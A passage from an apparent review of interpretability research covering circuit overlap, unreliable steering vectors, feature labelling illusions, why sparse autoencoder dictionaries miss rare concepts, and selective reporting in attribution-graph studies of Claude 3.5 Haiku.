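The circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur from prompt to prompt, but mostly because the model needs the same parts for every task. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Even the parts found in only one task's circuit were not specific to that task, except for addition. Removing the parts found only in the addition circuit eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy at addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks.

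Neurons show the opposite pattern. A task's circuit leaves out about 96% of the neurons that ranked highly on a typical prompt, although removing the few it includes usually does serious damage. Some of the inconsistency may be noise, since the top 10% contains more than 20,000 neurons and many of them could have tiny effects. Li and Subramani found that sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons.

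It is therefore hard to speak of "the" circuit for a task without saying which method found it. On a scale from 0 (no shared parts) to 1 (identical circuits), the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, when the parts were heads and MLP blocks. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, so the choice of method affected which components were found more than the choice of task did.

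Different circuits need not mean different mechanisms, though. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task in which a model is given a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and should continue with "D". They sorted tokens into four bands by frequency in the training text and extracted circuits for each band in five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different connections, but circuits from one band worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search within a single band also produced different circuits.

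The researchers conclude that a model often has several interchangeable routes and that the search picks among them somewhat arbitrarily. They checked that their tests could detect a real difference by using small models they had trained to follow two separate rules. Their results are good evidence that rare inputs can use the same mechanism as common ones, at least for copying. They did not examine the features inside a component, so those could still differ between rare and common inputs.

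Their result also complicates another finding by Wu and colleagues, who compared circuits for individual prompts and found that the circuits grouped by sentence template. In GPT-2 small, the templates for verb agreement split into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. Wu and colleagues infer that the model uses different circuits for different wordings, and that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task. Low overlap alone cannot establish this, but they also describe a case in which they tried to use one prompt's circuit to encourage plural verbs on another prompt and made singular verbs more likely instead.

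### Steering that works on average

Steering gives a clearer example of an average that hides opposite effects. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to make some behaviour more likely. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, built such vectors from questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. They averaged the difference between the model's activations at the two answers over many questions. They then added the resulting vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how far the logit of the answer showing the behaviour exceeded that of the other answer. Steerability is the slope of the line through these measurements. If it is negative, adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely.

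Suppose the slope is +2 on 60 questions and −1 on another 40. The average slope is +0.8, so a graph of the average rises steadily even though 40% of the questions move in the wrong direction. Tan and colleagues found something close to this when they tested Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B on 40 datasets. In several datasets, almost half of the questions moved the wrong way. Division by a number near zero cannot explain these reversals, because steerability is a slope and not a ratio.

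Part of the variation had nothing to do with the behaviour. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was "A" rather than "B", or "Yes" rather than "No", although the researchers had balanced the options. In other datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found across 36 such datasets that steering was more reliable when the differences that went into the average pointed in similar directions. Researchers can check this before they use a vector, which gives them a partial warning of unreliable steering.

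*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal post, shows the problem in a dataset about support for gun rights, where the average rises smoothly while a significant fraction of examples move the other way. In the post's second case, from the Mary and John task, one sparse autoencoder latent seemed important across the whole dataset but was only involved when the sentence began with the repeated name, as in "When John and Mary". The same split affected Miller and colleagues' faithfulness scores. The post recommends reporting the variance with the average. It also warns against removing examples until the variance is small, because this can lead researchers to choose data that fit their hypothesis.

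### Labelling a feature from its strongest examples

To find out what a neuron or latent represents, researchers run a large collection of text through the model and list the passages that activate it most. A person or another language model then labels the neuron or latent based on what those passages share. *DECODE* (2026) gives the example of a feature that activates on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which would get the label "mathematics".

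Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that such labels can depend on the text collection. They studied neurons in the vector that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, computes for a whole sentence in its last layer. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who looked at only one of these sources would have formed a clear but probably wrong idea of what the neuron does.

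Bolukbasi and colleagues then showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how each set was chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets made up of the sentences that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of the random sets. Across four text collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Random directions in BERT's activation space, which nobody expects to mean anything, produced patterns 82% of the time.

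This happens partly because sentences from each collection occupy their own region of the activation space, where sentences with similar meanings are close together. In almost any direction, the furthest sentences in a collection tend to come from one corner of its region, which differs between collections, so they resemble one another. Bolukbasi and colleagues did, however, find some directions along which the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily. Within a single collection, 23 to 30% of the pairs of neurons and words they checked showed such a trend, but only 7.4% showed one in both the novels and the Wikipedia question-answering passages.

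Sparse autoencoders may suffer less from this illusion, because their training pushes each latent to be inactive on most text. Researchers have also changed how they write and test labels. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a language model writes a label after seeing up to ten of a latent's strongest examples and up to five from each quarter of its range of activations, so as many as 15 of the 30 examples come from the weaker three quarters. A second model then uses the label to predict which other passages activate the latent. Some of the passages that don't activate it are chosen to be difficult because they activate a similar latent.

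A label can score well on a test of this kind and still be too broad. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) checks whether a latent activates on newly generated text that should activate it. Eight of the latents it examined had label scores above 0.9 out of 1 but did not activate on any of the new text. The format of the generated passages may explain three of these failures. The other five suggest that a label can correctly describe the passages that activate a latent but leave out a further condition for activation.

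### When the strongest activations are the best evidence

There is also a good case for looking at extremes. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, studied concept vectors, directions that represent concepts such as "car" or "joy". A token's activation is the dot product of its vector with the concept vector. They used images and texts in which people had marked where each concept occurs, so they could compare tokens inside and outside the marked parts.

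Most activations were ambiguous. In a dataset of images of surfaces and materials, even at the best layer of Llama 3.2 11B Vision, only about 40% of the tokens inside a concept had a higher activation than 98% of those outside it. But most images that contained the concept had at least one such token. Goldberg and colleagues therefore counted a concept as present if any token exceeded a threshold. They compared this rule with rules based on the average token, the last token and other summaries, and with asking the model directly. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected and has a maximum of 1.

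| Dataset | Strongest token | Average token | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (COCO) | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Surfaces and materials (OpenSurfaces) | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Student essays (PERSUADE) | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Emotions in text (GoEmotions) | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

For most concepts, detection worked best when the threshold admitted only the top 5 to 10% of activations inside the concept. Lowering the threshold picked up more real cases but also too much noise.

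Goldberg and colleagues explain this with a model of an attention head that both reads and writes along the concept's direction. If token i has activation s_i, then after one layer it has:

new s_i = s_i + λ Σ_j α_ij s_j

Here λ is the strength of the head's output, and α_ij is the attention that token i gives to token j, which is greater when both have high activations. Tokens with high activations therefore attend more to one another, and their activations increase more. The researchers prove that the difference between any two tokens' activations grows at each layer, and that differences among the highest activations grow fastest when a few tokens are far above the rest. After enough layers the effect reverses and the top activations even out, but real models seem to stop before that point. The proof does not explain why a few tokens start with higher activations than the rest.

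These results justify using strong activations to detect a concept that somebody has already defined and labelled, which is a different problem from working out what an unknown feature means. The extremes also differ in size. The ten strongest of the 164,246 sentences in the Quora collection are the top 0.006%, a much smaller share than the top 5 to 10% of activations within a concept. A researcher could sample widely from that top 10% and see much more variety than the ten strongest examples contain.

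The results show that an observer cannot reliably tell from a weak activation whether the concept is present, not that weak activations are meaningless. The model might still use many weak activations together, which the detection experiments did not test. If an unusual instance of a concept activates its vector only weakly, it would also fall below the threshold, and the F1 scores of 0.57 and 0.45 leave room for many such misses. For sparse autoencoder latents, detection worked about equally well whether the threshold admitted a small or a large share of the activations. The strongest activations may therefore have no special advantage for these latents, which are the features that researchers most often label from their strongest examples.

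## Why feature dictionaries miss rare concepts

Researchers can label a latent for a concept, or set a threshold for it, only if the sparse autoencoder has a latent for that concept. Training, rather than the researchers, determines which concepts get latents. It reduces an error averaged over a large body of text, so whatever occurs most often has the most weight.

### What the training objective rewards

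A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector x by adding up a few directions from its dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Their objective was equivalent to this:

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

loss = average over tokens of [ |x − x̂|² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) ]

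Here d_i is the unit-length direction of latent i, f_i(x) is its non-negative activation, and b is a constant vector. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is a penalty that keeps most latents at zero on any one token.

Suppose a feature occurs on a share p of tokens and adds a vector of length a to the activations, at right angles to everything else. Without a latent for this feature, the reconstruction misses that vector every time, at an average cost of p × a². With a latent, the loss on those tokens is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest when f = a − λ/2. The latent therefore reduces the average loss by:

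saving = p (a − λ/2)²

For a strong feature, this is close to pa². If one feature is 100 times rarer than another, it has to be about ten times stronger to save as much. A feature weaker than λ/2 saves nothing, however common it is.

The formula has no term for what the model does with a feature. A feature that is active once in ten million tokens and makes the model help with a cyberattack each time therefore has the same value to the autoencoder as an equally rare and equally strong feature for an obscure village.

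### A worked example, and the limit set by training data

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out which features a dictionary of limited size should contain. If all features are equally strong and each needs one latent, the best dictionary with N latents covers the N most common features. They also assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature follows a power law:

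p_i ∝ i^−(1 + α)

The loss from missing features then falls in proportion to N^−α. Michaud and colleagues had applied the same mathematics to models themselves in 2023. If a model learns skills in order of how often they are needed to predict text, and those frequencies follow a power law, its loss also falls as a power law.

In an invented example, p_i = i^−1.5, so α is 0.5. Every feature has a strength of 1, the penalty is negligible, and the researchers train on 10 billion tokens.

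| Latents | Rarest feature with a latent | Reconstruction error that remains | Times that feature occurs in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Once in a million tokens | 0.77% | 10,000 |
| 1 million | Once in a billion tokens | 0.077% | 10 |
| 100 million | Once in a trillion tokens | 0.0077% | Probably never |

The smallest dictionary removes more than 99% of the error. The next 990,000 features together remove less than 1%, so a low reconstruction error is poor evidence that a dictionary includes rare features.

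The last column shows a second limit. An autoencoder cannot learn a direction for a feature that hardly ever occurs in its training text. If it needs 1,000 examples of a feature, 10 billion tokens are enough for only the 46,000 or so most common features, and adding latents would not help. Filling a dictionary of a million latents would take a trillion tokens.

Templeton and colleagues make a similar calculation with a milder assumption, that the N-th most common feature occurs about once in N tokens. The amount of training data then has to grow in proportion to N. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the amount of data, so ten times as many features would take about 100 times as much compute.

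Scarce data can also keep small dictionaries from capturing rare concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes an autoencoder for bird photographs in which the latent that best matched "purple underparts" retrieved four images of birds without them. The paper attributes this to the very small number of birds with purple underparts in the dataset.

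### Which chemical elements get a latent

Templeton and colleagues tested whether a concept's frequency predicts whether a real dictionary contains it. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt that ended with a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents with the highest activations on the last token. The model wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether the description was specific to the concept.

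Chemical elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had a latent, and those mentioned rarely did not. The researchers then compared 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent was similar across the categories. In all three dictionaries, this frequency was slightly lower than one divided by the number of live latents, meaning those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

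| Latents in the dictionary | Dead latents | Live latents | Concept has an even chance of a latent if it occurs slightly less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | Once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | Once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | Once in 12 million tokens |

Capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would, by extrapolation, take a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Templeton and colleagues think they have probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model contains. Finding all the features with their methods would take much more compute than training the model did.

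A latent counts as dead if it is never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so the test can count latents for rare concepts as dead. A latent for something that occurs once in 50 million tokens has about an 82% chance of failing the test. Some of the 22 million dead latents in the largest dictionary could therefore represent very rare concepts, although many are surely useless.

The relationship with frequency is still strong evidence, because it held across categories and dictionary sizes. But the researchers measured frequency by searching for a word with a space on either side, so they counted "lead" the metal and "lead" the verb as the same word. The autoencoders' training text also closely resembled the model's, so the result cannot show whether a rare element lacks a latent because the autoencoder saw too little of it or because the model did.

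Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but researchers found latents in the largest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs.

The reconstruction may still contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Someone who searched the dictionary for New York City would find no single latent for it, so they would have to know which combination to look for.

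They also mention a more hopeful possibility for safety. One of their latents is active both on security vulnerabilities in code and on general discussions of vulnerabilities. If this is typical, a behaviour that a model almost never shows could still have a latent, because people often write about it. They call the evidence very preliminary. Their training text also contained no user–assistant conversations, so anything the model represents only in that format would have been hard for the autoencoder to learn.

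### What a larger dictionary adds

A larger dictionary partly solves this problem. The dictionaries with 4 million and 34 million latents had a group of latents for earthquakes that had no counterpart in the smallest dictionary. But larger dictionaries also split concepts that smaller ones already cover. A single latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the next and eleven in the largest.

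*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes this splitting as common as dictionaries grow, with many new latents that are only narrower versions of old ones. It also describes a related problem called absorption, in which a general latent can stop responding to cases that have their own latent. For example, a latent for numbers may stop responding to dates once a separate latent for dates exists, so a researcher who monitors only the numbers latent would miss the dates.

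In one small test, absorption did not seem to be worse for rare features. *C²R* (2026), which introduces a training method to reduce absorption, measured absorption in 26 features for the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 2B. The rates for Q, J and X were below 0.1, no higher than for common letters such as C and S. If anything, absorption rose slightly with frequency. But even words beginning with Q are common compared with the concepts that Templeton and colleagues could not find, so this is weak evidence about very rare concepts.

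Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a more optimistic account of growth. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, and prove that a sufficiently accurate sparse dictionary must contain the most common ones. A feature is certain to be included if:

p_i ≥ C × (p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + … + p_M)

Here m is the number of latents, M is the total number of features, which are ordered by frequency, and C is a constant. To be guaranteed, a feature has to be more common, by some factor, than all the features beyond the m-th together. As the dictionary grows, their combined frequency falls and more features are guaranteed.

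The guarantee is weak for rare features. With the frequencies in the invented example, the number of guaranteed features grows only as the cube root of m, so guaranteeing ten times as many features would take a thousand times as many latents. In simulations, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

They tested the theory on two models that turn a text into a single vector, using dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger one. More common features were more likely to persist. This persistence contradicts the idea that larger dictionaries mostly replace broad latents with narrower ones.

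Some broad latents also disappeared and came back. In one model, the best latent for words that start with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then improved again at the largest sizes. The dip vanished when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many latents at once as the largest did, which suggests that limiting the number of active latents had caused much of the splitting.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested the effect of this limit on artificial activations made from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. They trained an autoencoder that could use only five latents at a time, and it mixed features that tend to occur together into the same latents. Its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the 50 correct directions under the same limit, so training would move away from the correct directions. Chanin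 and Garriga-Alonso believe that most autoencoders in common use have too few active latents. If so, a rare concept might have a latent and still be hard to recognise, because the latent also contains parts of other features.

### How the training text changes the dictionary

If how often a concept appears in the text determines whether it gets a latent, training on different text should produce a different dictionary, even for the same model. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text. They split their data once by whether it came from Wikipedia and once at random. Between 26% and 59% of the directions in a dictionary had a match in the dictionary trained on another collection.

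They present this as evidence of stability, and agreement was far higher than with principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions, which gave at most 15% and usually close to zero. But this result also means that 41% to 74% of the directions had no close match. Features that were common in both collections were more likely to be shared, as the theory predicts. The lack of a latent for a concept can therefore reflect the training text as well as the model.

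Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, use this dependence to find rare concepts. They start with a general autoencoder and a small sample of text on the chosen subject, search a large collection for similar text, and continue training the autoencoder on what they find. A concept that is rare in ordinary text may be fairly common in the retrieved text, so its p in the saving formula rises.

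For physics, they began with a sample of 9,200 tokens and retrieved 13.9 million more from a general web collection. They then fine-tuned an autoencoder with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2B. To measure coverage, they listed the ten output tokens that each latent promotes most and counted how many of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialised autoencoder covered a much larger share of the rare tokens than one fine-tuned on the whole web collection, and many of these were physics terms. The test shows that latents promote the right words, but not that the model uses them as physical concepts.

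Muhamed and colleagues also changed how the losses on different examples are combined. Ordinary training minimises their average. Their alternative, tilted empirical risk minimisation, gives extra weight to examples with a high loss:

tilted loss = (1/t) × log( average of e^(t × loss) )

Suppose 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one unusual example has a loss of 5. The average is 1.04, so the unusual example barely affects it. With t = 5, the tilted loss is 4.08, and almost all of it comes from the unusual example. Training with the tilted loss improved the detection of rare concepts, but the resulting latents gave less precise control over individual concepts. A high loss can also come from noise or garbled text, so the extra weight does not always go to something worth learning.

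In their main practical test, they used the method to stop a classifier from relying on gender. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, then removed the latents that carried gender. Specialised autoencoders raised accuracy by 12.5% for the group it classified least accurately. This shows that a dictionary made for one subject can be more useful, but gender is not a rare concept in biographies. The approach also requires the researcher to know the subject in advance and have some examples of it.

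### Curved features that take up many latents

The calculation so far assumed that each feature is a single direction and needs one latent, but some features are curved. A model might represent the days of the week as points on a circle, for example, which no single direction can describe. An autoencoder can approximate a circle with four latents, or more closely with 24 that each cover a short arc. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath call this tiling, and ask whether it could use up latents that would otherwise go to rare features.

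They suppose that the loss on a curved feature falls as n^−β when it has n latents. If β is small, the loss keeps falling slowly for a long time. Take a curved feature that occurs on 10% of tokens, with β = 0.05 and 1,000 latents already. One more latent reduces the average loss by about:

0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000^−1.05 ≈ 0.0000035

A latent for a new feature of strength 1 that occurs once in a million tokens would reduce the average loss per token by at most 0.000001. Training should therefore add the 1,001st latent to the circle and leave the rare feature out.

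The outcome for a large dictionary depends on whether β is larger or smaller than α, the exponent that describes how quickly frequencies fall:

- **If α < β,** the number of features in the dictionary grows in proportion to the number of latents, as it does without curved features.
- **If β < α,** the number of features grows only as N^((1 + β)/(1 + α)), so they make up an ever smaller share of the latents.

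With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the second exponent is 0.7, and 100 times as many latents would represent only about 25 times as many features. A single curved feature can cause this. In a simulation where the most common feature was curved and all others were simple, a dictionary with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features.

The paper does not settle which case applies to real autoencoders, because its estimates of α are uncertain. If features correspond to the skills in the 2023 theory, published scaling laws for language models imply an α between 0.07 and 0.34. The other estimate comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, where the frequency of latents falls as rank to the power −0.57 or −0.74. Michaud and colleagues read this as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, but by their own definition the power should be −(1 + α), which would make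 α negative. The results for Claude 3 Sonnet suggest an α near zero, if concepts enter the dictionary in order of frequency. A negative or near-zero α would put real autoencoders in the first case, where tiling does little harm.

To measure β, they trained autoencoders on artificial shapes. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling after 10,000 latents. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. They consider this second geometry more realistic, because features vary in strength, and say it is probably the best argument against the problem.

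If tiling were widespread, many latents should also point in almost the same direction as their nearest neighbour. Few did in Gemma Scope. An older image model had more such pairs, but some of them may have been duplicates. Tiling of common features may make the problem worse, but it does not look like the main reason that dictionaries miss rare ones.

### What remains unexplained

Even the largest dictionaries leave part of each activation unexplained, a remainder researchers have called "dark matter". It could plausibly consist of rare features that do not yet have a latent. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested this hypothesis on public autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations.

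A simple linear function of the original activation could predict much of an autoencoder's error. Depending on the autoencoder, it explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector and 70% to 95% of the variance in its size. This suggests that autoencoders mostly fail to capture certain broad regions of the activation space, and that their errors are not random.

In the middle layers, the part of the error that a linear function could not predict stayed about the same size as the number of latents increased, provided that the number active at once stayed fixed. If this part contained features that only lacked a latent, it should have shrunk. Engels and colleagues therefore think that the missing features are mostly in the linear part, which did shrink. They also trained new autoencoders on each part, and the one for the nonlinear part reconstructed its data less well and produced latents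 that were harder to interpret.

When Engels and colleagues replaced a language model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's predictions got worse, and the nonlinear error contributed to this in proportion to its size. Choosing the active latents more carefully for each token hardly reduced this error. Using the outputs of autoencoders from earlier layers reduced it more.

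Larger autoencoders also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so dictionaries seem to miss two kinds of structure. A larger dictionary and more data should eventually reveal rare features that are directions, but may never reveal structure that is not a sum of a few directions, even if it is common. The second conclusion extrapolates a trend beyond the sizes tested so far, and it applies most clearly to the middle layers.

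### Whether models also represent rare facts differently

An autoencoder can find a concept only if the model represents it as a direction, or something close to one. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model does so depends on how often the concept occurs in its training text. If rare concepts are less likely to be represented this way, rare facts would be harder to read with any tool that looks for directions.

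They studied about 25 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they looked for a single linear function that does the same work as the model's many layers:

o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the model's middle-layer representation of the subject, such as France, and o is the final representation, from which the model produces the answer, "Paris". The researchers calculated W and b from only eight examples. To test the linear function, they used it to edit the representation of one subject so that the model would give the answer for another, and recorded how often this worked.

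The success rate was strongly correlated with how often the subjects and objects of a relation occur together in the training text (r = 0.82). The correlation was weaker for the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59). Once the average pair had occurred together often enough, the edits worked more than 90% of the time:

| Model | Parameters | Average co-occurrences needed |
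|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1 billion | About 4,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | About 2,000 |
| OLMo 7B | 7 billion | About 1,000 |

The researchers checked versions of the OLMo models saved during training, and the threshold held at every stage. Relations that reached the threshold early in training also had a good linear function by then. Some relations below the threshold had one too, so frequency is not the only cause. The thresholds describe averages over a whole relation, so we cannot conclude from them that an individual fact becomes linear after 1,000 mentions.

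Unlike many circuit researchers, Merullo and colleagues did not restrict the eight examples to facts the model gets right. Examples it got wrong worked just as well, so at least this method does not require the model to answer correctly.

These results suggest that part of the frequency bias comes from the model, but the thresholds are very low. The final version of OLMo 7B had processed about 2 trillion tokens, so 1,000 co-occurrences is about one in 2 billion tokens. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet began to lose concepts at about one in 12 million. The comparison is rough because the models and the things counted are different, and a linear function from countries to capitals is not the same as a direction for each country. Still, models seem to represent linearly many things that are far too rare for current dictionaries to capture, so the dictionary limits what can be found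 more than the model does.

### What larger models add

Whether dictionaries can keep up with larger models depends on which mechanisms those models add. In 2026, Michaud described two scenarios. If larger models mainly add ever rarer mechanisms, dictionaries have to grow with them. If larger models instead add mechanisms that are hard to learn but often used, dictionaries need not grow as much.

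The first scenario follows from the 2023 theory, in which a model learns the most useful skills first. Suppose a new model has ten times as many skills as the old one, and the frequency of each skill is proportional to one over its rank. The new model's rarest skill is then ten times rarer than the old model's. A dictionary would need ten times as many latents and ten times as much data, and therefore about 100 times the compute. Facts about obscure people and places fit this scenario well.

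An example of the second scenario would be a better way of keeping track of a long argument. A small model might lack this skill because learning it takes many layers or a lot of training, even though the text constantly requires it. If the larger model uses the skill on one token in 10,000, a training set of 10 billion tokens contains a million instances, so rarity is not an obstacle. The mechanism could still be hard to interpret if it is diffuse or does not correspond to a few directions.

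The most useful evidence would be how often a larger model uses the mechanisms that a smaller one lacks. Researchers could train dictionaries on two models from the same family, identify the larger model's latents that have no counterpart in the smaller one, and compare their frequencies with those of the shared latents. Under the first scenario, the new latents should be much rarer. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with dictionaries of several sizes, because feature splitting also produces narrow latents that look like new, rare features. Parameter decomposition could provide a separate check, since it does not rely on a dictionary of activations.

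Comparing the two models' losses token by token would take less work but be less conclusive. If the larger model improved mainly on rare names, that would support the first scenario. But rare tokens can depend on a common mechanism, as Makou and colleagues found for copying, and predicting a common word can require a rare fact.

There is little evidence so far. OLMo 7B represented relations linearly when they were about a quarter as frequent in the training data as they had to be for OLMo 1B, which suggests that larger models learn rarer facts. But Merullo and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions about size from three models, and the first scenario was most likely to hold for factual recall anyway. Larger models probably gain both obscure knowledge and more general skills.

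### Detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones

An incomplete dictionary can still be useful, so researchers have also tested what existing ones can do. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear classifiers trained directly on the model's activations did better than classifiers that used sparse autoencoder latents, especially on kinds of prompts absent from the training data. The team then deprioritized research on sparse autoencoders.

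Other evaluations from that year had similar results. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) discusses one by Kantamneni and colleagues, who compared the two approaches on 113 classification tasks, such as identifying whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers based on latents did no better than classifiers based on the original activations, even when examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. One reason is that the latents are an incomplete summary of the activation, so they cannot contain more information about the concept than the activation does.

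Peng, Movva and colleagues reply that these tests all start from a concept somebody has already named. They argue that autoencoders are better suited to discovering concepts nobody thought to look for, because they produce a list of concepts without needing any specified in advance. One example is a search for concepts that predict which news headlines people will click on. In another, Lindsey and colleagues used a related kind of dictionary to study Claude 3.5 Haiku and found features they had not specified beforehand.

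The distinction is reasonable and explains why the same tool has done badly in some studies and well in others, but it is less helpful for rare behaviours. Researchers who already know what a rare behaviour looks like can collect or write examples and train a classifier, or specialise an autoencoder as Muhamed and colleagues did. Otherwise, they depend on a general dictionary, which is least likely to have a latent for something that hardly ever occurs in its training text.

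## Reporting the cases that worked, and testing on unselected text

Gaps in a feature dictionary limit what researchers can find on any prompt. Researchers narrow the evidence further when they choose which analyses to write up. If a team traces 20 prompts, understands five and publishes only those, each account may be correct, but readers will overestimate how often the method works. Few teams report how many attempts failed. Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku is an exception, and gives a rough idea of how strong this selection can be.

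### How researchers build an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method behind that study. They begin by training a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Instead of reconstructing activations, a transcoder reads the input to an MLP block and predicts the block's output. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can add to the predicted output of that layer's MLP and every later one:

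ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_{k→ℓ} a_k

Here a_k contains the feature activations at layer k, W_{k→ℓ} contains the directions that these features write to layer ℓ, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted output of layer ℓ's MLP. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%.

Substituting these predictions for the real MLP outputs gives a replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so for each prompt the researchers add the missing part of every MLP's output as an error node, which has no label and no inputs. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and hold them fixed. These corrections guarantee that the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that the two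 models use the same mechanism.

The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likely output tokens. With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight. Even a short prompt can have millions of these connections, so the researchers rank the nodes by their total influence on the output and prune the rest. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes. Features and tokens in that graph accounted for 70% of the input to its important nodes, and keeping 236 nodes raised this to 87%.

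Finally, the researchers group related nodes by hand. The prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", activates three features for the word "digital" in different forms and contexts. Only the initial D matters here, so the researchers group the three together. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. They also leave out features that they consider necessary but boring, such as those that only indicate that a prompt is about numbers.

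To test their account, the researchers suppress or activate whole groups in the original model. They choose the labels and groups before measuring any effects, which helps guard against fitting the story to the results. But they usually try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. Some agreement between the account and the test is also nearly automatic, because with attention fixed, a direct connection in the graph will almost always produce the expected change. The informative results are those further downstream, especially changes in the model's output.

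### Insight on a quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, which they describe as a "biased sample" shaped by the limits of their tools. Even in these cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The success rate on ordinary text could be higher or lower than a quarter, because the team did not draw its prompts at random from what people ask Claude. Some prompts used to develop the method, such as "5 + 3 =" and "The opposite of 'hot' is", were very clear-cut, but researchers who want to learn where a method breaks also try hard ones. Whether an insight is satisfying is also a matter of judgement.

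Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs, meaning that each shows a mechanism operating in at least one context. In their study of rhyming poems, Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, although the researchers had expected the model to find the rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". Suppressing them at other tokens had no such effect.

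One well-tested poem is enough to refute the claim that language models never plan ahead, but not to establish how often they do. The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems it examined. It says that in the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words. If the team had studied only the poems where it found these features, the results would have suggested that the model always plans.

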